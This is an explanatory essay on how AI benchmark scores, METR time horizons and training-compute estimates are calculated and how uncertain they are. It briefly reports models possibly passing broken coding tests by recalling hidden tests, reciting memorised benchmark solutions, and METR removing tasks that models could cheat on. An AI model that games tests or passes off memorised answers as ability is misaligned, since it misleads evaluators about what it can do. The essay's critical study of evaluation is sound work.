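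In about a third of the 138, the tests required details that the description didn't mention. One task's tests only accepted a function named `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In about a fifth, the tests checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug in a mathematics function, but the tests came from a repair that fixed three bugs.

The 59.4% is a share of only the problems that o3 found difficult. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark, so a model with no inside knowledge would tend to level off at around 84%, which scores were already close to.

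OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, and then audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers counted 249, so the error rate is itself uncertain. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation.

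By then the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. On others, the model may have guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required.

### Contamination

OpenAI's other reason for dropping SWE-bench Verified was contamination. The bugs in the benchmark's problems and their fixes are public, and AI companies train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this parameter was added around version 4.1 of the software.

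To find out how common this was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official solution and could change its approach between turns. One AI judge rated how much the tested model had memorized, and a second checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. All three models could recite parts of some official solutions. Gemini could reproduce a problem's description and fix from its ID number alone.

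Reciting a problem is strong evidence that a model saw it in training, but failing to recite it is weak evidence that the model didn't, because a model can benefit from a solution it can't repeat word for word. Recitation is also hard to turn into a corrected score, because testers rarely know what fraction of the answers the model has memorised. If that fraction is c and the model would solve a fraction p of the rest, it scores c + (1 − c)p. With c at 20% and p at 60%, the score is 68%.

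Testing models on new questions written in the style of the old ones gives a closer estimate of how much contamination raises scores. When researchers did this for GSM8K, some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, and models that were more likely to generate the original questions tended to fall further. Many of the leading models showed little or no drop. Contamination can therefore raise a model's score without accounting for most of it.

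Another approach is to test models on material from after their training. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. On a version OpenAI built with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, it scored 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Memory may not explain the whole drop, since the newer vulnerabilities may also be harder. Even so, the 100% score greatly overstates Astra's success rate against new vulnerabilities.

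Keeping problems secret helps prevent contamination, but the secrecy is seldom complete. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on them, but it means outsiders have to take more on trust. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a different safeguard for the newer FrontierMath Erdős. As solutions to its open problems appear, Epoch AI can exclude any problem solved before a model's training cutoff and compare models on the rest.

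### Prompts, tools, attempts and computing budgets

Even with sound questions and no contamination, two testers can get different scores from the same model. Two common software packages for running GPQA-Diamond word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures are 0 and 0.5. The effect is small on a multiple-choice test like this but can be very large on tests where a model has to act over many steps. Epoch AI notes that the company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own programming interface and the standard one.

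Failed connections can also be scored as wrong answers. When Epoch AI tested Gemini 3 Pro on FrontierMath, 10 of the 290 problems kept failing for technical reasons, and Epoch marked them wrong. That could have lowered the model's score by up to 3 points, as much as the score's standard error. In another case, a hosting company didn't receive the setting for how long a model should reason, so the results for "low", "medium" and "high" were all the same.

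Epoch AI's October 2025 post shows how much the computing budget and the number of attempts can affect a score. GPT-5 scored 25% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 with a limit of 100,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. With a limit of one million, it scored 29%. It had hit the old limit on only 3% of problems, so some of that gain was probably luck. Over 32 attempts, it solved 46% of the problems at least once. Epoch AI had meant to run all these tests at GPT-5's "high" setting, but a bug caused them to run at "medium".

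Tools can change which problems a model solves without changing its score much. ChatGPT Agent was the only system with web search in that comparison. Its single-run score was 27%, slightly below GPT-5's, but over 16 runs it solved 14 problems that no other system had ever solved.

The scaffold had a far larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. In the official version, the model lost its private reasoning after every move, and its oldest moves disappeared once the record grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising the older moves raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

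ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these results on its semi-private games:

| Thinking effort | Standard scaffold | Scaffold with OpenAI's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

OpenAI argues that its own settings are the fair ones because customers use the model that way. ARC Prize replies that a shared, minimal scaffold is the only way to compare companies on equal terms, and that a future general intelligence should be able to work with one. Both positions are reasonable as long as each score is labeled with its settings, and ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

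Comparing scores from different test settings can be misleading. OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had used the standard scaffold and Astra had not, which OpenAI explained in a footnote. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it repeated the comparison without the footnote. On the standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7%, still a huge improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

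Some of the launch figures changed after publication, too. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Claude Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath Tier 4 had gone from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Those scores correspond to 36, 32 and 34 correct answers out of 41. At 78%, Astra's lead grows from four problems to eight and becomes statistically significant. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the scaffold and the run.

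### Two older disputes: o3 and Llama 4

The best-known argument over test settings concerns o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 with a score of more than 25% on FrontierMath. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the public version and got about 10%. A Lightnews summary of TechCrunch's story on the discrepancy suggested that the earlier figure came from an internal version that used more computing power.

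Epoch AI lists three possible reasons for differences of this kind: OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, may have let the model compute for longer, and tested on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. A 15-point gap between tests of those sizes is about four standard errors, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

OpenAI had also announced a lower score. An Epoch AI evaluator, commenting on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, pointed out that o3 and the smaller o3-mini each had two results, one of at most 10% and one of at least 25%. The evaluator had read o3-mini's reasoning from its high-scoring run and found that it was extremely long and that the model often caught its own mistakes. So the 25% may well have been a real result, but it took more computing than ordinary users were getting, and it was the number people remembered.

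Both o3 scores are now outdated. They come from the version of FrontierMath that had errors in 42% of its problems, and current models score close to 90% or above on the corrected version.

Meta's Llama 4 raised a different problem in April 2025, because Meta advertised a ranking earned by a different version from the one it released to the public. Meta claimed second place for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers to their question, but the entry was an "experimental" variant tuned for conversation. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked around 32nd. LMArena changed its policies and said that Meta should have been clearer.

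The variant's rating may have been statistically sound, since thousands of voters did prefer its answers. But the name on the leaderboard led readers to credit the result to a different model. According to TNW, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the company had fudged its Llama 4 results.

### Human baselines

Readers often can't make much sense of a score without knowing how well people do on the same test. The usual figure for human experts on MMLU is 89.8%, but no group of experts ever took the test and got that score.

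Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced MMLU in 2020, tested ordinary people hired through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, who got 34.5% right, but they only estimated how experts would score. For questions that came from a real exam, they used the score of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exam. They made an educated guess where they could find no such score. Their overall estimate for experts was "approximately 89.8%".

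The paper discloses all this, but people soon dropped the "approximately". In December 2023 Google announced that Gemini Ultra, with 90.0%, was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU. The margin was 0.2 points, which is smaller than the standard error of about 0.25 points that Gemini's score has from sampling alone. The expert figure is also uncertain, and nobody can calculate by how much because part of it is guesswork.

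Gemini's 90.0% also depended on a special setting, in which the model produced 32 answers to each question and gave the most common one if enough of them agreed. With the usual prompt of five worked examples, it scored 83.7%. The claim that Gemini had passed human experts therefore relied on a favourable setting and an estimate of the experts' score. Most launch announcements, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, no longer report MMLU scores.

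ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the ARC-AGI-3 games, and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among players who finished it. Players who gave up don't count, so on hard levels the baseline describes the more successful players. OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would score 48% on this scale.

ARC Prize writes in its summary that Astra used fewer moves than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. Its own definition compares Astra with the median player who completed the level, which is a tougher standard, so the summary's wording understates the result. But Astra reached 96% using the scaffold with OpenAI's memory features, while the human players had no scratch pad.

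### Evidence that developers' scores hold up

Companies can get a higher number in many ways. To check whether they routinely overstate their GPQA-Diamond results, Epoch AI took one leading model from each of eight developers and compared the published score with its own runs.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Standard error of Epoch AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 |
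| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Even the difference for Llama 4 Maverick, the model in the leaderboard dispute, is within one standard error. Mistral's published score came from an outside tester that the company endorsed, so it is weaker evidence about the company's own reporting.

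With standard errors of 2 to 3 points, the check could easily miss a company overstating its score by less than roughly 4 to 6 points. Six of the seven scores that developers measured themselves are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven are about a point higher on average. That might reflect a slight bias, but seven coin tosses would split at least that unevenly one time in eight.

GPQA-Diamond is also close to a best case because it has a fixed list of multiple-choice questions and no tools, which leaves few settings to adjust. The results give good reason to trust developers' scores on similar tests, but much less reason to trust their scores on ARC-AGI-3 or SWE-bench, where the scaffold matters a lot. Epoch AI and the developers used the same questions and answer key, so a wrong answer in the key or a memorised question would have raised or lowered both scores together.

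## How time horizons are calculated and how uncertain they are

A time horizon, like a benchmark score, is calculated from a list of tasks that a model passed or failed. METR combines these results with the time each task takes people and fits a curve to get a number of hours. That figure is simple enough that the International AI Safety Report includes it. Faulty tasks, contamination and test settings affect a time horizon just as they affect a benchmark score, and the human times and the curve can introduce further errors.

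### Tasks, human times and repeated runs

From January 2026 until its November update, METR used a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest between 20 and 30 hours. The suite includes 66 very short software tasks, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and 5 from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. A typical task is to write a function or train a classifier, and a program checks the result.

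Each task has to be one coherent piece of work. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each solve one. A real multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system, where fixing one fault exposes another.

About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If three people finish in 1, 2 and 4 hours, METR multiplies the times together and takes the cube root, which gives 2 hours. The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes, because it gives more weight to the slowest person. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, according to Drew Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians who reanalysed its data in October 2026. For those tasks, it used an expert's estimate of the time.

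METR first tries a new model on a small separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold, then runs the main suite. METR's methods page lists six attempts per task, while a METR research note from March gives eight as typical. Repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so six attempts at one task provide much less information than single attempts at six tasks. If each attempt were an independent draw at the success rate that a METR-style curve predicts, a model would pass every attempt or fail every attempt on about 60% of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time.

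### The curve

METR assumes that a model's chance of success falls smoothly as tasks get longer. Alexander Barry sets out the formula in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the March 2026 note he wrote for METR. It is equivalent to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope, which controls how fast success falls off. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and p is one half. This S-shaped curve is called a logistic curve, and each model gets its own h and β.

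Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate:

horizon at success rate p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model's time horizon at success rate p is its 50% horizon multiplied by (1/p − 1)^(1/slope). Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and a slope of about 0.6. For an 80% success rate, 1/p − 1 is 1/4, so its 80% horizon was 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 12 × 0.099 ≈ 1.2 hours.

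| Human time for the task | Predicted success with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 91% |
| 1.2 hours | 80% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 30 hours | 37% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a small change in the required reliability changes the horizon a lot. The 12-hour and 1.2-hour horizons come from the same curve at different success rates, and a horizon quoted without its success rate could be either. At 99% success, the same formula gives 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

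METR fits the curve by finding the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives each task a weight of 1 divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4. METR uses the models' release dates only after fitting the curve, when it plots the horizons by date to show the upward trend.

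### What the confidence interval covers

METR calculates its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the results at three levels. It draws task families at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way. It fits a new curve to the resampled results and records where the curve crosses 50%. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of those crossing points form the interval.

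The interval estimates how much the horizon would vary if METR had used other tasks of the same kind. Barry considers this the largest source of uncertainty and says it is often a factor of two in each direction. The interval doesn't account for errors in the human times or the possibility that the logistic curve has the wrong shape.

METR also calculates each model's interval separately. All models attempt largely the same tasks, so an unusually easy batch would raise all their horizons together. As with benchmark scores, two models can have overlapping intervals even when a task-by-task comparison clearly favours one of them.

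### The January 2026 revision

Changing the tasks can substantially change even a carefully calculated time horizon. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53. Most of the edits and removals addressed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that models could easily cheat on. METR then retested 14 models.

| Model | Old horizon in minutes (95% interval) | New horizon in minutes (95% interval) | Change |
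|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 0314 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Most of the new estimates fell within the old intervals, as they should. But the new estimate for GPT-4 1106, 3.6 minutes, is below its old lower limit of 4.0. It had looked more than 50% better than GPT-4 0314 on the old tasks, but the two versions are level on the new ones.

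METR changed its testing software at the same time. To separate the two effects, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes most of the overall changes to the tasks and to chance, but this comparison shows that retesting with new software can change a horizon by a third.

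The revision increased the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or longer from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for the best models. The upper limit of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks, one fewer than before the revision, and the times for the other 26 were estimates.

In May 2026, an example on METR's methods page still used GPT-5's old time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, although METR had revised the estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes in January.

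### Why the slope matters

Strong models pass most of the suite, so few tasks are long enough to show where their success rate drops to 50%. The estimated 50% horizon then depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve, which comes mainly from shorter tasks. Suppose a model is known to succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 1.2 hours. Its 50% horizon is 12 hours if the slope is 0.6, under 9 hours if it is 0.7, and 19 hours if it is 0.5.

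In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had made every fitted curve too shallow. The fitting software applied a penalty that grew with the square of the slope (β²), a technique called regularisation that statisticians use to keep fitted values from becoming extreme. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models, lowered those of weak models, and generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

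Language models occasionally fail tasks that take a person a minute or less, and this also distorts the estimated time horizon. A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on such short tasks, so even a few failures make it fit the data very poorly. The fitted curve is therefore shallower and crosses 50% at a longer task length.

Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though it now passed more tasks. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. The curve's shape therefore accounts for part of the tenfold gap between the two published horizons.

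Barry then tried eleven other ways of fitting the results, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and simple rolling averages. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods gave horizons that differed by a factor of about 1.5 at 50% success and 2 at 80%. Most gave a lower 50% horizon than METR's.

Barry also tested how well each method predicted results on task families it had not been fitted to. A logistic curve with one slope for all models did best. Nguyen and Fithian likewise found that it outperformed METR's method on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. Barry's figures imply that this curve would give Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

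### Public tasks and uncertain human times

The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving those tasks out changes most models' 50% horizons by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

There is only weak evidence that contamination explains the drop. Nearly all of the drop comes from the RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one of them, its success rate was 100%, up from 0% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorised answers. RE-Bench tasks mostly involve writing code that runs faster or scores better, and Opus 4.6 is good at that kind of work in general. Barry concludes that a few tasks can have a large effect on a horizon, even when the results are genuine.

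The human times are also rough. Barry compared different people's times on the same task, and estimates with later measurements. About 80% of single attempts were within a factor of three of the true time, and about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four. A task estimated at 16 hours could therefore take as little as 4 hours or as much as 64.

Random errors like these probably raise the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest listed times will include many whose times are too high, just as the top scorers on an exam include many who were lucky. When Barry capped every task at 8 hours, recent models' horizons fell by 10–15%.

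He also tried SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds more random error to the human times, measures how much the horizon rises, and projects backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. For Opus 4.6 it gives 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it.

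| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's published method | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 hours |
| One slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| SIMEX correction for errors in human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Private tasks only, with SIMEX correction | 5 hours 20 minutes |

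All of these fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but the last is at its lower edge, and two of Barry's other combinations are slightly below 5.3 hours.

Another correction would raise the horizons instead. METR averages only the times of people who succeed. If two people finish a task in 5 hours and two others give up after 8, METR records 5 hours, although a typical person would need longer. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, horizons rose by 28–47%. A rise of that size would take Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to between 15 and 18. Barry's note lists failed human attempts as something he had not yet modelled, so readers can only judge roughly how the two sets of corrections balance. "About 12 hours" is probably best read as a working day or two.

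### Saturation

The suite also had few tasks left that Opus 4.6 always failed. Cotra counted 19 software-engineering tasks in the suite that METR estimated would take people more than 8 hours. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably.

The formula can still return a time horizon when a model saturates the task suite, because the curve continues past the longest task, whereas a benchmark score stops at 100%. The upper limit of Opus 4.6's interval is 66 hours, more than twice the length of any task in the suite. It is also 5.5 times the model's estimate, so the narrower intervals that METR gained from its January expansion were gone one model generation later.

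METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged the problem and called for much longer tasks. On May 8, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned about measurements above 16 hours. Above that level, the 50% crossing point depends on a few tasks between 16 and 30 hours long, and the human times for most of them are estimates. A model with a true horizon of 20 hours would be hard to distinguish from one with a true horizon of 60.

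The true horizon of a strong model could be well above the measured one. Cotra pointed out that AI agents had already produced a web browser and a C compiler, which would take one person weeks or months. The projects were very well specified and the results were imperfect, but they exceeded what most people would expect from a system with a 12-hour horizon.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded with a new suite, an update by Kinniment and colleagues that added tasks METR expects to take people far longer. Newsroom America reports that the update also added more open-ended tasks.

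Faisal's figure of a working week for GPT-6 Astra didn't include a success rate. Suppose Astra's slope is also 0.6. If a 40-hour week is its 50% horizon, its 80% horizon is about 4 hours. If the week is its 80% horizon, its 50% horizon is about 400 hours, or ten working weeks.

The first reading fits the earlier figures. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart in February at 12 hours, and OpenAI announced Astra seven months later. By then, the horizon would have grown to about 46 hours with the update's doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 37 hours with a doubling time of 4.3 months. Both are close to a working week, so Astra's result cannot show which doubling time is right. Starting from Opus 4.6's interval instead of its point estimate, the 3.6-month doubling time gives a range of 20 to 250 hours.

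The new suite's longer tasks fix the old suite's most obvious weakness, but most of its human times are estimates, which Barry found to be less accurate than measurements. Models also did much worse on the new open-ended tasks. In one, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a week therefore applies to work with checkable answers.

### Levels and trends

If every human time in the suite were twice its correct value, every horizon would be too, but the ratio between any two horizons and the doubling time would stay the same. This is why the error that moved every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in ErnestScribbler's check barely changed the doubling times.

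An error that grows with task length would change the trend. GPT-4 1106's horizon was 3.6 minutes and Opus 4.6's was 12 hours, a 200-fold rise, or 7.6 doublings. If METR gave its hardest tasks to unusually fast people, so that the longest human times are half what they should be, the real rise would be 400-fold, or 8.6 doublings, and the doubling time would be about 12% shorter. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to test this.

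An error of a factor of 2.3 in an estimated time horizon is serious for someone deciding whether to trust a model with a day's work. It matters less for a forecast. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so correcting the error moves the date at which models reach any given task length by a little over four months.

Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption in METR's formula, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. They instead estimated each task's difficulty from which models could solve it, so the data determined the size of each step. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30.

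The alternative method predicted held-out results better than the single-slope curve on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mainly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals, but the two methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest models.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly. The match is good evidence that METR's chart tracks a real and steady improvement, but it can't confirm the doubling time, because the rescaling fits the scores to METR's figures as closely as possible. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, but they warn that the relationship between human time and AI difficulty may change again beyond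 30 hours, which is where the newest models now are.

The approach has also worked outside METR's tasks. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied it to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two curves produced nearly the same ranking of models and similar horizons. The paper concludes that such horizons summarize one benchmark and depend on the human baseline and the kind of task.

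METR's studies of other fields found similar exponential trends at very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. In some fields, a time horizon means very little. On video-understanding tasks, for example, the time humans needed hardly predicted which tasks AI could do, so a model with a two-hour horizon might fail many ten-minute tasks and pass many ten-hour ones.

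### How the choice of period changes the doubling time

Doubling times change little when the human times change, but they vary a lot with the tasks and the period. METR published these figures in January 2026, except for the last, which is from the November update. The growth column shows how much time horizons would grow in three years at each pace.

| Period and suite | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth over three years |
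|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025, old suite | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 48-fold |
| Since 2023, old suite | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 99-fold |
| Since 2023, new suite | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 330-fold |
| Since 2024, old suite | 109 days | not given | 1,100-fold |
| Since 2024, new suite | 89 days | not given | 5,300-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | not in press reports | 1,000-fold |

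The new suite gives the same doubling time for the whole record, 196 days, but METR had not retested GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and had to reuse their old results. For the period since 2023, the new suite gives a doubling time about a fifth shorter than the old one did, because the older models' horizons fell and the newer ones' rose. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

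Rounding the doubling time also affects projections. METR describes 196 days as seven months, but it is closer to six and a half. Over three years, the horizon grows 35-fold if the doubling time is exactly seven months and 48-fold if it is 196 days.

Over three years, doubling every 7, 4.3 or 3.6 months multiplies a time horizon by about 35, 330 or 1,000, respectively. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about ten working weeks, two working years or six working years. Even for the 131-day (4.3-month) estimate alone, three-year growth ranges from 110-fold to 1,200-fold across the 95% interval.

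A short period describes current progress better, but it contains fewer models, so each new one can shift the result. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, with several more models on the chart, METR's figure for the whole period since 2024 was 109 days on the same older suite, shorter than his figure for either year. Someone who chooses the starting year after looking at the chart may also start at the beginning of a steep stretch, which will tend to produce a fast trend even if part of the steepness is luck.

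The longer record averages over periods when AI companies worked in different ways. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* contrasted growth of about 3.3-fold a year under the old trend, when time horizons doubled every seven months, with tenfold growth at the recent pace. It attributed the faster growth to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The November doubling time of 3.6 months also equals tenfold growth a year, so by that measure growth has not returned to the old pace.

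The yearly figures have the same problem as the doubling times. METR's January doubling times of 131 and 89 days are equivalent to about sevenfold and 17-fold growth a year. Neither can be soundly compared with November's 110 days, because the task suite changed in between and the press reports don't state which period the November figure covers. Progress would seem to have sped up if 110 days were compared with 131, and slowed down if it were compared with 89.

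## Estimates of training compute and cost

Other people can repeat the tests behind benchmark scores and time horizons, but nobody will repeat a training run just to measure its compute. Outsiders therefore calculate training compute from whatever the developer has disclosed. The calculation is only multiplication, and the uncertainty comes from the inputs, which may be published figures, second-hand reports or guesses.

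### Counting the operations

One method uses the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. In a standard model, every parameter takes part in processing every token, which requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula is therefore:

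training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the training budget Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The formula leaves out some operations, mainly those that relate the tokens in a text to each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, compares it with a more detailed calculation for the same model, which gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, about 7% more. The simple formula gives a very good estimate when a developer publishes the size of its model and dataset.

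Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula needs the number of active parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The active parameters give 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion by mistake would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, which is 18 times the correct figure. This error would move the estimate from a third of the EU's legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to six times the threshold.

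### Working from the chips

The other method uses the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips actually achieve. It is below 100% because the chips spend some time waiting for data and for each other. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models.

Training Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million Nvidia H100 chip-hours, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the chips could have performed about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP if they had run at peak speed throughout. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 35%. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours and assumed utilisation of 30% to 50% would have estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ to 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

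Peak speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Chips like the H100 are about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of its calculations. Training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip hours. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that gives 3 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP using the 16-bit peak, or 6 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ using the 8-bit peak. Even someone with the exact chip hours could therefore overestimate the model's training compute by a factor of three and place it at the EU threshold.

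Estimates get much rougher when the developer discloses nothing. Suppose outsiders believe a company used 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for 60 to 120 days at 25% to 50% utilisation. Sixty days is about 5.2 million seconds, so the lowest estimate is 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5.2 million × 0.25 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Length of training | 25% utilisation | 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
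| 60 days | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 120 days | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

The whole range is above the EU threshold, and its top reaches California's threshold of 10²⁶. A database that listed only the middle value, 5.2 × 10²⁵, would not show that California's law might apply.

The number of chips is often a guess too. For one OpenAI training run, Epoch AI estimated that 40,000 to 100,000 H100s ran for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying all the low values gives a cost of $130 million, and multiplying all the high ones gives $1.2 billion. Those extremes are unlikely, because every input would have to be low or high at once. If the errors are independent and each range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile, the same percentiles for the cost are roughly $200 million and $750 million, which is still nearly a fourfold range.

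### Estimates from scores and remarks

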